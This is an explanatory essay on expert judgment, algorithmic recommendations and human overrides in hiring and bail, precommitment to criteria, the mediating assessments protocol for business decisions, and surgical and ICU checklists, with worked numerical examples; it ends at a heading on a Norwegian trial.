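Some experts notice things that formulas leave out. Gary Klein, a psychologist who long studied such experts, and Daniel Kahneman, who long studied errors of intuition, wrote a joint article expecting to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. They could not at first explain how, but when researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of these were the opposite of the signs in adults.

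Kahneman and Klein conclude that such intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. A sick infant shows early signs, and the nurse soon learns whether the infection was real. There are almost no such cues to the future price of a share, so experience in predicting it produces confidence without skill. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid, but he was spreading the disease himself by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between.

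Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he knew each of them well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted how candidates performed there, but he felt no less certain about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among personnel selectors, college admissions officers and court judges. A lack of feedback may explain part of the poor performance. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

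Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for using a formula: a trustworthy set of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and circumstances stable enough that the formula does not go out of date. Some decisions may suit neither expert intuition nor a fitted formula, possibly including the first judgments about whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold.

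### What happens when people override

In principle, letting experts override a formula could combine its consistency with their knowledge of unusual facts it leaves out, such as a broken leg. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied whether managers use overrides this way. They followed 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers were encouraged to use the ratings but could hire whom they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of all workers left within about three months, after weeks of paid training.

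In this study, an exception means hiring someone while an applicant with a better colour goes unhired. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Four greens remain, so the yellow hire counts as four exceptions. The most possible was 18, from hiring three yellows, so the manager's exception rate is 4/18, or 22%. That was also the average across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants.

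Hoffman and colleagues found that workers hired by managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations left sooner, even when the managers compared worked at the same location and had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more should have hired better workers. In the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions were accepting shorter service in exchange for higher productivity.

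The study was observational, since nobody assigned some managers more freedom than others. The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. Jobs that good applicants turn down may also be jobs that people leave quickly. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit these problems with statistical controls. Even if they succeeded, the result describes managers' average tendencies and does not show that any particular exception was a mistake. It also cannot separate bias from honest error, because a manager who prefers people with similar hobbies and one who misreads interviews would produce the same pattern.

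Judges differ in how well they override an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The data ran from October 2016 to March 2020 (National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial and recommended whether to release them, but the judge could disagree. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

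The second finding is evidence against a blanket ban on overrides, since a few judges evidently knew something useful. To identify those judges, a court would need a long record of each judge's overrides and their outcomes, but the outcomes are missing for every defendant a judge detained. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate what those defendants would have done if released, and their result depends on these estimates. Both studies concern decisions that people make thousands of times, and neither covers overrides made under commercial pressure, such as those at credit rating agencies.

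Recommendations can change decisions for reasons other than the information they contain. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%, perhaps because a judge who follows one gets less of the blame if things go wrong. Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright found that, as a result, lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

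For organizations unwilling to give up expert judgment, Kuncel and colleagues suggest starting from the formula's score and allowing only limited adjustments. They also suggest recording the reason for each adjustment, so that the organization can later check whether the adjustments helped. In 2013 they described both ideas as needing research.

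## Committing to hiring criteria before seeing the candidates

A manager who overrides a formula has to go against a visible score. If nobody has fixed the weights, whoever compares the candidates can decide what matters while looking at them. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), the most direct test of advance criteria in hiring, tested whether people use this freedom to favour one sex, and whether committing to criteria first prevents this.

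### Redefining the job to fit the candidate

Suppose a city has two finalists for police chief. The man scores 8 out of 10 for education and 4 for toughness, and the woman scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, they tie at 6. If education counts for 60% and toughness for 40%, the man wins by 6.4 to 5.6. Swapping the weights makes the woman the winner. Reasonable people could defend either set of weights, so we cannot tell from this one decision whether the person who chose the weights was biased.

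Experimenters can test whether people adjust hiring criteria to suit a candidate by giving different people different versions of the candidate's file. In the police chief task, participants treated education as more important to the job when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it. A female applicant's education made no such difference. In another of the three experiments, the job was professor of women's studies, and the criteria shifted in favour of women.

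Participants agreed on what each applicant could do, whether man or woman, but changed their view of what the job required. If stereotypes had changed how they saw the applicants, they would have rated a man as tougher than a woman with the same file. The trivia players in Kunda's review similarly changed the standard by which they judged a future opponent.

Evaluators who thought they were more objective made more biased judgments. In a 2007 follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen made some participants feel objective before they judged the applicants, and these participants relied more on their sexist beliefs. People who are sure they are objective may trust whatever comes to mind. Biased judgments could also make people feel more objective, since a person who has just found a good reason for a choice will feel objective about it.

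In the 2005 commitment experiment, participants who committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender showed no discrimination. They fixed the criteria and their weights in advance, but not how to score the applicant on each one. This presumably worked because a person who would rather hire a man can't tell whether giving education more weight will help if they don't yet know whether the educated applicant is a man.

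Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, independently found the same kind of shifting justification. In six studies of hiring and college admissions, participants who favoured a candidate because of gender or race justified the choice by inflating the value of whatever qualifications that candidate had. This let them appear unbiased to themselves and others. Participants favoured their own group in some studies and a different group in others, so the mechanism does not seem to depend on the direction of the preference. This is relevant to the results researchers got when they repeated the police chief task.

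### What happened in a larger replication

*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) combined materials from the first 2005 experiment and the 2007 follow-up in a new study large enough to detect small effects. Eric Uhlmann was one of the researchers, so the replication was only partly independent. The team also asked 194 other scientists to forecast the results.

Of these forecasters, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. On average they predicted that male evaluators would favour male candidates by 0.36 standard deviations and that female evaluators would favour them by 0.11. The male evaluators actually favoured women by 0.13 standard deviations, and the female evaluators showed almost no preference (0.02 in favour of men). If the evaluations follow a normal distribution, a preference of 0.13 means a woman would get a better rating than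 a man with the same file about 54 times in 100.

The other original findings also failed to replicate, and some reversed. Candidates' gender had no overall effect on the criteria participants endorsed. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift the criteria, but in favour of women. Making men feel objective also increased their preference for female candidates.

The original results may have been due to chance, since Tierney and colleagues describe the samples as small. Attitudes may also have changed in the 15 years between the studies, or participants may have guessed what the study was about and tried not to look sexist. The last explanation got the most support, because people who had taken part in similar studies before were more likely to favour women. Men who had first received a blow to their self-image favoured women less. Perhaps protecting their ego then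 mattered more to them than how they appeared, but Tierney and colleagues call this idea highly speculative.

The replication did not include the commitment experiment, in which participants fixed criteria in advance. It still weakens the evidence for commitment, because it casts doubt on the bias that commitment appeared to remove. If the original bias was a chance result, we learn little from its disappearance in the commitment experiment. If attitudes have changed instead, people may still bend criteria toward whomever they now prefer, as the participants who felt most objective did, and commitment might still stop them.

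Small samples also make it hard to show that a remedy "eliminated" a bias. Doing so requires comparing the gap between male and female applicants with and without the remedy. If an experiment has four groups of 30 people, one for each combination of gender and remedy, the standard error of the change in the gap is √(4/30), or about 0.37 standard deviations, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.7 either way. With an experiment of that size, researchers could miss a substantial remaining bias or mistake chance variation for an effect of the remedy.

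Researchers still treat the finding as established. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) list precommitment among promising methods, and the 2005 experiment is their only example of its use against discrimination. They recommend committing to criteria that actually predict the outcome.

### Committing to a method before seeing the results

In a newer test of commitment, reported in the doctoral dissertation *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) asked people to evaluate research on whether young children do better at home or in day care. Some of the studies used random assignment, in which chance decides which kind of care each child gets. Others used statistical matching, which compares similar children whose parents chose differently. Before learning the results, some participants had to say which method they considered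 more valid.

Participants who had not committed themselves rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, as supporters and opponents of capital punishment did in the 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Participants who had committed themselves judged the evidence in ways their initial beliefs did not predict, and they changed their minds more in response to the evidence. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data from a large sample and confirmed the effect that Ebersole had predicted in a preregistered plan.

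This is better evidence that commitment works than the hiring experiment, but the bias it removed came from people's beliefs rather than their desires. Because the two usually go together, Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross tried to separate them. In 2011, they studied future parents who believed home care was better for children but intended to use day care. These parents had a reason to hope they were wrong, and they favoured whichever method suggested that day care was just as good.

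Ebersole used the same materials with many more people, including some who were already parents. This time the conflicted participants judged the studies according to their beliefs rather than their hopes, so Tierney and colleagues found no wishful thinking that committing to criteria in advance could have reduced. Parents who had already chosen a form of care were no more or less biased than people who only expected to have children, so a larger personal stake did not seem to matter. Tierney and colleagues planned this comparison of hopes and beliefs after Ebersole had collected the data, and hopes and beliefs are both hard to measure accurately.

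The distinction matters for an AI developer because it may have hopes tied to a planned launch as well as beliefs based on experience with earlier models. The evidence that commitment works is stronger for beliefs than for hopes. But its benefits are also more debatable for beliefs, because a well-founded belief can be a fair reason to doubt a study.

For example, suppose a reader is 80% sure that home care is better and thinks a new study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50%. The probability that a sound study favours day care is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, compared with 0.5 for a flawed one. If the study does favour day care, the chance that it is sound falls from 50% to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. If it favours home care, the chance rises to 60%. A reader who had committed to treating both results alike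 would ignore this information. Ignoring it would make their judgment of the study worse if they had good grounds for the 80%, but better if the 80% was a prejudice.

In Ebersole's other experiments, participants reported how well they expected to do on a difficult anagram task, some before doing it and some only afterwards. Those who reported afterwards gave predictions closer to their actual scores and changed their opinion of their own verbal ability less. People who state a standard after seeing a result may sincerely believe they held it all along, and so learn less from the result.

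### Fewer errors and fairer errors

If commitment narrows a gap between groups, it may do so by reducing noise or by reducing bias. Axt and Lai (2019), in *Reducing Discrimination*, distinguish the two with signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. They use "noise" to mean how poorly an evaluator tells qualified candidates from unqualified ones, which is broader than disagreement between evaluators. They use "bias" to mean a lower cutoff for one group than for another.

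Their example is a technology company that chooses 50 interns from 50 men and 50 women, with 25 qualified applicants of each sex. Suppose the company makes 20 mistakes about each sex, and 75% of all the mistakes favour men, either because it hires an unqualified man or because it rejects a qualified woman. Among the men, it wrongly hires 15 and wrongly rejects 5, so it hires 25 + 15 − 5 = 35. By the same reasoning it hires 15 women. In general, with *E* mistakes about each sex and a share *p* of them favouring men,

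men hired − women hired = 2*E*(2*p* − 1)

The gap is zero if the company makes no mistakes or if its mistakes favour each sex equally often. Otherwise the company can narrow the gap by reducing either *E* or *p*.

| | Mistakes about each sex | Share favouring men | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 75% | 35 | 15 |
| After better training in reading applications | 4 | 75% | 27 | 23 |
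| After a warning about favouring men | 20 | 55% | 27 | 23 |

(These totals differ from the ones that Axt and Lai print, which do not add up to 25 qualified applicants of each sex.)

Both remedies cut the gap from 20 to 4, so a company that counted only how many men and women it hired could not tell the remedies apart. But the training does not change the tendency to favor men, so the gap would return if next year's applications were harder to judge. The warning still leaves 40 mistakes in 100 decisions, including many wrong hires.

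Across eight studies with 7,921 participants, Axt and Lai found that most remedies affected either bias or noise, but not both. Changing how much time evaluators had, or how motivated they were to attend to relevant information, changed the noise but not the bias. Asking them not to favour a particular group reduced the bias but not the noise. Combining that request with requiring them to take longer reduced both. Hiding the applicants' group also reduced both. It eliminated the bias and made evaluators better at judging qualifications, perhaps because they had less to distract them.

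In earlier work that Axt and Lai cite, a warning helped when it named the biasing feature, physical attractiveness, but not when it referred generally to "irrelevant characteristics." Telling a committee to be careful is therefore likely to reduce its errors without changing which candidates they favor, and telling it to be unbiased may have no effect unless someone also tells it which way it is likely to err.

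None of the eight studies tested committing to criteria. Commitment could plausibly work by directing attention to relevant qualifications or by stopping evaluators from adjusting the weights to suit a favourite. Axt and Lai note that the measures in the 2005 hiring experiments cannot separate these two mechanisms. Separating them requires knowing which candidates are really qualified, and nobody can say whether a tough police chief is better than an educated one.

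If judgments are very noisy, reducing the noise may be the easier way to narrow a gap. Axt and Lai give the example of research grants, for which a 1993 analysis put the median reliability of a single reviewer's rating at .33, where 1 means perfectly consistent. More detailed instructions for scoring a proposal's weaknesses might then do more for fairness than a warning about race.

### From the laboratory to a hiring committee

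The participants in these hiring experiments judged imaginary applicants and would never work with the person they chose. A real committee argues about its criteria, has to defend its choice, and may have had a favourite before it advertised the job. The experiments make it plausible that people adjust their criteria to favour a candidate they already prefer, and that committing early makes this harder, but they do not show how much bias a real employer would remove this way.

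Criteria can also be hard to write down. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women of colour in universities, offers the 2005 result as advice for hiring professors, but adds that search committees often struggle to write down exactly what they are looking for and that their preferences tend to be idiosyncratic. Criteria can also change after hiring. One woman in academic medicine described meeting a requirement for advancement and then discovering a new one.

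Committees that do agree on criteria still have to interpret them. *Sure you are ready?*, a study of how universities recruit professors in science and engineering, found that recruiters interpreted seemingly objective criteria subjectively and used different arguments about men and women. It suggests relying on specific, carefully defined signals that anyone can observe, but concludes that even these cannot eliminate gender bias.

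## The mediating assessments protocol

An organization that does not want a formula to make its decisions can still choose its criteria early and score each one before reaching an overall verdict. Daniel Kahneman first tried this in the 1950s as a lieutenant in the Israeli army and later recommended it for large business decisions.

### The army interview

In 1955 the army asked Kahneman, then 21, to set up a new interview for recruits. RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011) describes the old system, in which an interviewer chatted with each recruit for fifteen minutes and then made a decision. These decisions did little to predict how the recruits later performed.

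Kahneman had just read Meehl's book on experts and formulas. In Annie Duke's podcast interview *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, he recalled choosing six traits, such as sociability and sense of responsibility. Interviewers asked factual questions about one trait, scored it, and only then went on to the next. The interviewers were bright, trained, and used to trusting their intuition, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after scoring all six traits and rate how good a soldier the recruit would be.

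A few months later, the army could compare the scores with the soldiers' performance. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the old interview had. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes rating predicted it just as well as that average, and the two together predicted it better than either alone. The army adopted the combination as its final score.

The intuitive rating could improve on the average only because it was not a copy of it. Suppose two standardized scores each have validity *r* and correlate *c* with each other. Their sum has a covariance of 2*r* with the outcome and a standard deviation of √(2 + 2*c*), so

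validity of the sum = *r* × √(2/(1 + *c*))

If *r* is .30 and the scores are identical (*c* = 1), adding them does not raise validity. Validity rises to .32 when *c* is .8 and to .35 when *c* is .5. Kahneman gave no correlations, so the size of the army's gain is unclear.

The comparison was also between an old system and its replacement, which changed both the interview questions and the order of judgment, so either change could explain the improvement. A later study suggests that the interviewer's personal impression was not essential. In *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982) found that a questionnaire given to groups predicted success in basic training about as well as the army's individual interview did, and they recommended it because it was cheaper.

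### From recruits to acquisitions

More than sixty years after the army interview, *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposed a similar procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, for decisions such as buying a company or launching a product. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of an option, made before anyone judges the option as a whole. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) illustrates the protocol with a fictional company, Mapco, which is thinking of buying its competitor Roadco.

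Mapco's strategy committee starts by listing seven assessments, including the chance that regulators will approve the deal, the quality of Roadco's managers, and the likelihood that the merger will bring the expected gains. Every relevant fact should fit under at least one assessment, and preferably only one, so that the board does not count it twice.

A team of analysts then writes a chapter on each assessment and ends it with a rating. The rating measures how strongly the evidence on that topic supports or counts against the deal, leaving aside how much the topic matters. Different analysts take different topics and work separately. One analyst has two topics and must finish the first before starting the second. An outside expert judges Roadco's managers, because analysts who have studied the company's recent results would struggle to ignore those results. The analysts must also report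 any evidence that contradicts their ratings.

Where they can, the analysts start from a reference class, a group of comparable cases. To judge the chance of regulatory approval, they first find out what share of similar deals regulators have approved. They must say where Roadco's product development department ranks among its competitors, rather than just call it "good."

At the board meeting, the directors take one assessment at a time. Each director rates it privately on a phone, a screen shows the spread of ratings without names, and the directors discuss it and rate it again. Nobody may discuss the deal as a whole until all seven average ratings are displayed. Then the board debates and votes as usual. The main exception is a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud, which ends the process at once. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony also advise taking make-or-break questions first, such as whether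 a new technology works at all.

The next table gives invented scores for a deal like this one. A score of 0 means the evidence is strongly against the deal, 50 means it is neutral, and 100 means it is strongly in favour.

| Assessment | Analysts | Board before discussion | Board after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Product development | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Cost savings | 65 | 60 | 65 |
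| Price | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Quality of managers | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Extra sales | 40 | 55 | 35 |
| Fit between the two cultures | 35 | 35 | 30 |

Suppose the directors' first ratings for extra sales ran from 20 to 90. The chair would spend more time on this topic than on regulatory approval, where the directors nearly agreed. One director might know that many of Roadco's customers already buy from Mapco, and the average rating might fall to 35 once the others heard this.

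The final ratings average 54, so a mechanical rule with equal weights and a cutoff of 50 would have Mapco buy Roadco. Under the protocol, however, the board still has to decide how much each assessment counts. A director who thinks that mergers usually fail because of people might count managers and culture three times as much as anything else, which lowers the average to 47. Another might count price and cost savings double, which raises it to 56. The protocol therefore fixes the criteria, much of the measurement and the order of work, but leaves the weights, the cutoff and the final decision open.

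How much freedom this gives the board depends on the ratings. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest ratings, so if all seven were above 50, no choice of weights could turn the average against the deal. If some were above 50 and others below, the board could reach either verdict by choosing different weights. *Noise* suggests that a board should expect mixed ratings, because separate assessments seldom fit together as neatly as the parts of an ordinary board presentation.

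### Why separate the assessments

The main purpose of separate ratings is to limit the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying officers' ratings of their men. The ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated with one another more strongly than he thought the traits themselves could.

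Halo effects can also change what a fact seems to mean. *Noise* recounts how one of its authors and a colleague separately interviewed a former chief financial officer who had left his last company after a few months. He told both that he had disagreed with the chief executive about strategy. The interviewer who already liked him took this as a sign of integrity, and the other took it as a sign of inflexibility. Written assessments are open to the same effect. At a venture capital firm that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe, colleagues could read the word "strong" in a report on a start-up's managers as praise or as a hint of doubt, depending on what they already thought of the company. A number is harder to reinterpret, though someone still has to choose it.

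Judging the parts of a question separately produces different answers from judging the whole. In an experiment in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants forecast directly whether a decision-maker would act, and also judged component questions from which the researchers could build a second forecast. Nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once in three questions. Given a chance to revise their answers, only 30% changed any, and those who did seldom removed the contradiction. A board's ratings and its overall impression can therefore easily disagree, but the experiment does not show which the board should trust.

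### Why estimate before talking

Private ratings matter because people who hear each other's opinions first tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* people has noise *s*, and any two people's errors correlate *c*. The noise in their average is then

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*)

If eight directors each have noise of 10 points in their ratings and their errors are unrelated, the noise in their average is 3.5 points. If hearing the chair's view first makes their errors correlate at .5, the noise in the average rises to 7.5 points, and the board loses most of the benefit of averaging eight ratings. Any bias that all eight share stays in the average in both cases, so private ratings don't remove the bias of a board that wants the deal.

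In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate quantities such as crime figures several times each. When students could see one another's answers, the answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

These students had little to tell one another except a number, but a director may know something that the others do not, so the protocol includes a discussion between the two ratings. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) recommends two older, similar procedures, the Delphi technique and the IDEA protocol, to counter group biases such as forced consensus. In both, people give estimates, learn what others think, and then revise their own.

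### Why look at similar cases

Kahneman told Duke how he learned the value of a reference class. He was writing a school textbook on decision-making with a group that included the chairman of an education department. He asked everyone to write down how long the book would take, and all the answers were between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the chairman how similar groups had done. The chairman said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought that their group was slightly below average. The chairman had known all this when he estimated about two years, but had not thought to use it.

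A reference class can also show when someone's standards are too lenient or too strict. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* summarizes the case for rating options by percentile, such as placing a start-up's founders in the top tenth of those the firm has met. If an investor puts 40% of all founders in the top tenth, the firm can see the mistake without waiting years to learn which companies succeed. The venture capital firm in the 2019 article keeps a list of dozens of founders for such comparisons, and committee members ask which of them a new founder most resembles on a trait such as technical skill.

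But someone has to choose the reference class, and often several are plausible. Kahneman advised considering them all and giving more weight to the more relevant ones, which brings back some of the freedom that the comparison was supposed to remove. He also said that good reference classes are hardest to find for new kinds of project, where people are most likely to be badly wrong.

### No trial of the whole protocol

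A search found no trials comparing the complete protocol with ordinary discussion. The best evidence is the venture capital firm's experience, as reported by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony. The firm's members said that the new procedure saved time, and they believed it had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. However, they had chosen the procedure themselves and knew when they had used it, and the article says that measurable effects would take years to assess. *Noise* adds that companies and government agencies using some or all of the steps have not found them slow or bureaucratic, but this report also comes from the protocol's inventors.

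The case for the protocol therefore rests mostly on evidence for its parts and on an analogy with hiring. In the Mapco story, the chief executive argues that options are like job candidates. Some committee members object that recruiters make many similar decisions, whereas an acquisition needs a lot of one-off work. The objection has some force, because hiring researchers could follow thousands of employees to see whether structure helped, but a company that makes one large acquisition in a decade cannot learn much from the outcome.

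Researchers could still test how the protocol affects noise. Commoncog describes "noise audits" at two financial companies, in which employees separately put a dollar value on the same cases. Two employees' values typically differed by 48% of their average at one company and by 60% at the other, while executives had expected 5 to 10%. Researchers could give many boards the same acquisition file, randomly assign half of them to use the protocol, and compare how much the verdicts varied within each group. To test for bias as well, they could give some boards a reason to want the deal.

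### Whether a board can still get the verdict it wants

A board with a favourite can influence the result before the final vote. Unlike the participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's commitment experiment, Mapco's committee already knows whom it will judge when it draws up its list. Many directors are also industry insiders who have opinions about Roadco. An investment fund that sets one list for all future start-ups is closer to the experiment.

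Postponing the final decision also does little for people who have already made up their minds. Kahneman told Duke that spelling out the separate judgments helps only if people make them before reaching a conclusion. A chief executive who has wanted to buy Roadco for a year may rate all seven assessments with the purchase in mind, even if she doesn't mention it during the meeting.

Such a board can most easily get the result it wants at the final step, by weighing mixed ratings to suit itself. *Noise* defends the open verdict partly on the ground that a formula would move the problem to the ratings, because decision-makers who know the formula change their ratings to get the answer they want. In the example above, the seven ratings total only 30 points more than the cutoff requires, so lowering each by five points would stop the purchase. Such small changes would probably go unnoticed, and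 the board would also lose an honest record of the evidence. The book adds that a formula cannot account for a decisive fact that nobody foresaw, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and that executives reject procedures that limit their discretion.

Its other answer is that the ratings constrain the final debate. With the list on display, a director who opposes a deal that most of the ratings support needs strong reasons. This is plausible when nearly all the ratings point the same way, but a board looking at four ratings above 50 and three below can easily justify either verdict. Displaying the ratings also constrains only directors who care what the others think, and if the whole board wants the deal, no one has to be persuaded.

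The argument about gaming is stronger, but it assumes that the people rating the evidence also want a particular verdict. The ballistics experts in the Denver bullet dispute had no say in the weights, and Mapco's analysts have none either, although the board can replace their ratings with its own. Explicit weights can also survive in practice. In a comment on the 2019 article, Ricky Morton, an adviser on large British government contracts, wrote that European procurement rules required him to assign them. He said political leaders and executives resented this, as Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony would predict, but he thought the method worked.

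The army let interviewers use their intuition but gave the resulting rating a fixed weight in the final score, a compromise the protocol does not adopt. If Mapco gave equal weight to its mean rating of 54 and an overall intuitive rating, the directors could still stop the purchase, but only by rating the deal as a whole below 46. Deciding after they saw the ratings that culture mattered most would not be enough.

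## Checklists in surgery and intensive care

An operating team has minutes at most to act when a patient stops breathing, while a board can spend weeks rating the parts of an acquisition. Hospitals often use checklists for such urgent work, and researchers have studied them more than any other fixed procedure for acting under time pressure.

### What a checklist fixes

The World Health Organization introduced its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team confirms the items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, for example, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation, and whether the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

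A checklist mainly fixes which actions staff take, so they have no scores to weigh or cutoff to apply. The checklist requires the surgeon to tell the team how much blood the patient is likely to lose, but it does not specify how to estimate the amount. It also does not help a doctor decide what to believe when a scan and a blood test suggest different diagnoses.

### Fewer deaths and infections

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 surgical patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals adopted the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

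The cause of the improvement is less clear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges after surgery. The next table shows how often staff completed all six and how often patients had complications.

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
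| 2 | 4% | 55% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% | 51% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 64% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 18% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% | 92% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 52% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Hospital 5 improved most, although none of its patients got all six steps in either period. The share of its patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, which probably explains much of the fall in wound infections from 20.5% to 3.6%. Hospital 1 was already completing the steps for nearly everyone, yet its complications fell by two-fifths, so something else must have caused the drop there. The introductions and briefings may have improved teamwork, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often these took place. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

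A programme in Michigan achieved an even larger improvement. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) covers 103 intensive care units that tried to prevent infections from central lines, tubes that end in or near the heart. Staff used a checklist to check that whoever inserted a line followed infection-control practices, and stopped anyone who did not, except in emergencies. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing lines that patients no longer needed.

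The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 about a year and a half later. A few units with very high rates probably inflated the first figure, since the median unit started at 2.7. The estimated fall was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals. Nearly half the units had no data from before the programme, but the fall was larger among the 53 that reported continuously from the start. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates persisted for another 18 months.

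The checklist was only one part of this programme. Units also got training, regular reports on their infection rates, a cart stocked with all the supplies for inserting a line, and a separate programme to improve their safety culture. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included the disinfectant chlorhexidine in their central-line kits, a problem that a checklist alone could not fix. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, and six weeks later 56 hospitals did. American Medical News (2007) reported that Peter Pronovost himself thought the result might have come from greater attention to the problem rather than from the specific steps.

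### How before-and-after comparisons mislead

Both studies compared hospitals with their own past, so anything else that changed over the same period could have affected the results. Suppose infections are falling by 4% a month everywhere because hospitals are buying better disinfectants. After 18 months they will have fallen by 52%, so a useless checklist introduced at the start will seem to have halved them. Hospitals may also adopt a checklist after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

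Haynes and colleagues kept their study to less than a year because they thought such a large change was unlikely to happen that quickly on its own. Pronovost and colleagues pointed out that infections had not fallen as much outside Michigan. Both defences are reasonable, but a programme in England shows how easily a general trend can be mistaken for the effect of a programme.

The programme, called Matching Michigan, ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in groups at different times. In adult units, infections fell by about 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.5 across all the groups. But each new group started at roughly the rate the previous group had reached after training, and infections did not fall any faster after a group was trained. Infections that patients caught before intensive care, which the programme did not target,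 fell in parallel. English hospitals had already been under pressure for several years to reduce infections of all kinds.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, describe this as a possible failure to outperform the secular trend, the change already under way. They interviewed 98 staff and observed work at 19 units. They found that the recommended practices were already in wide use, even at the two units that had not joined the programme. At 11 of the 17 participating units, the main or only response was to start collecting data on infections.

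This is weak evidence against the practices themselves, because the programme had little left to change. Units waiting to join could also read about the methods on a public website and adopt them early, which would have hidden some of the programme's effect. Starting to collect data may also have reduced infections. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* cites a 1985 American study in which intensive surveillance and control programmes cut hospital infections by up to 30%.

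Infection counts also depend on how often a hospital tests for infection. In 17 English units where outside reviewers checked the reporting, the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days. A unit that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections, even if its care is no better.

### A randomized rollout in Norway

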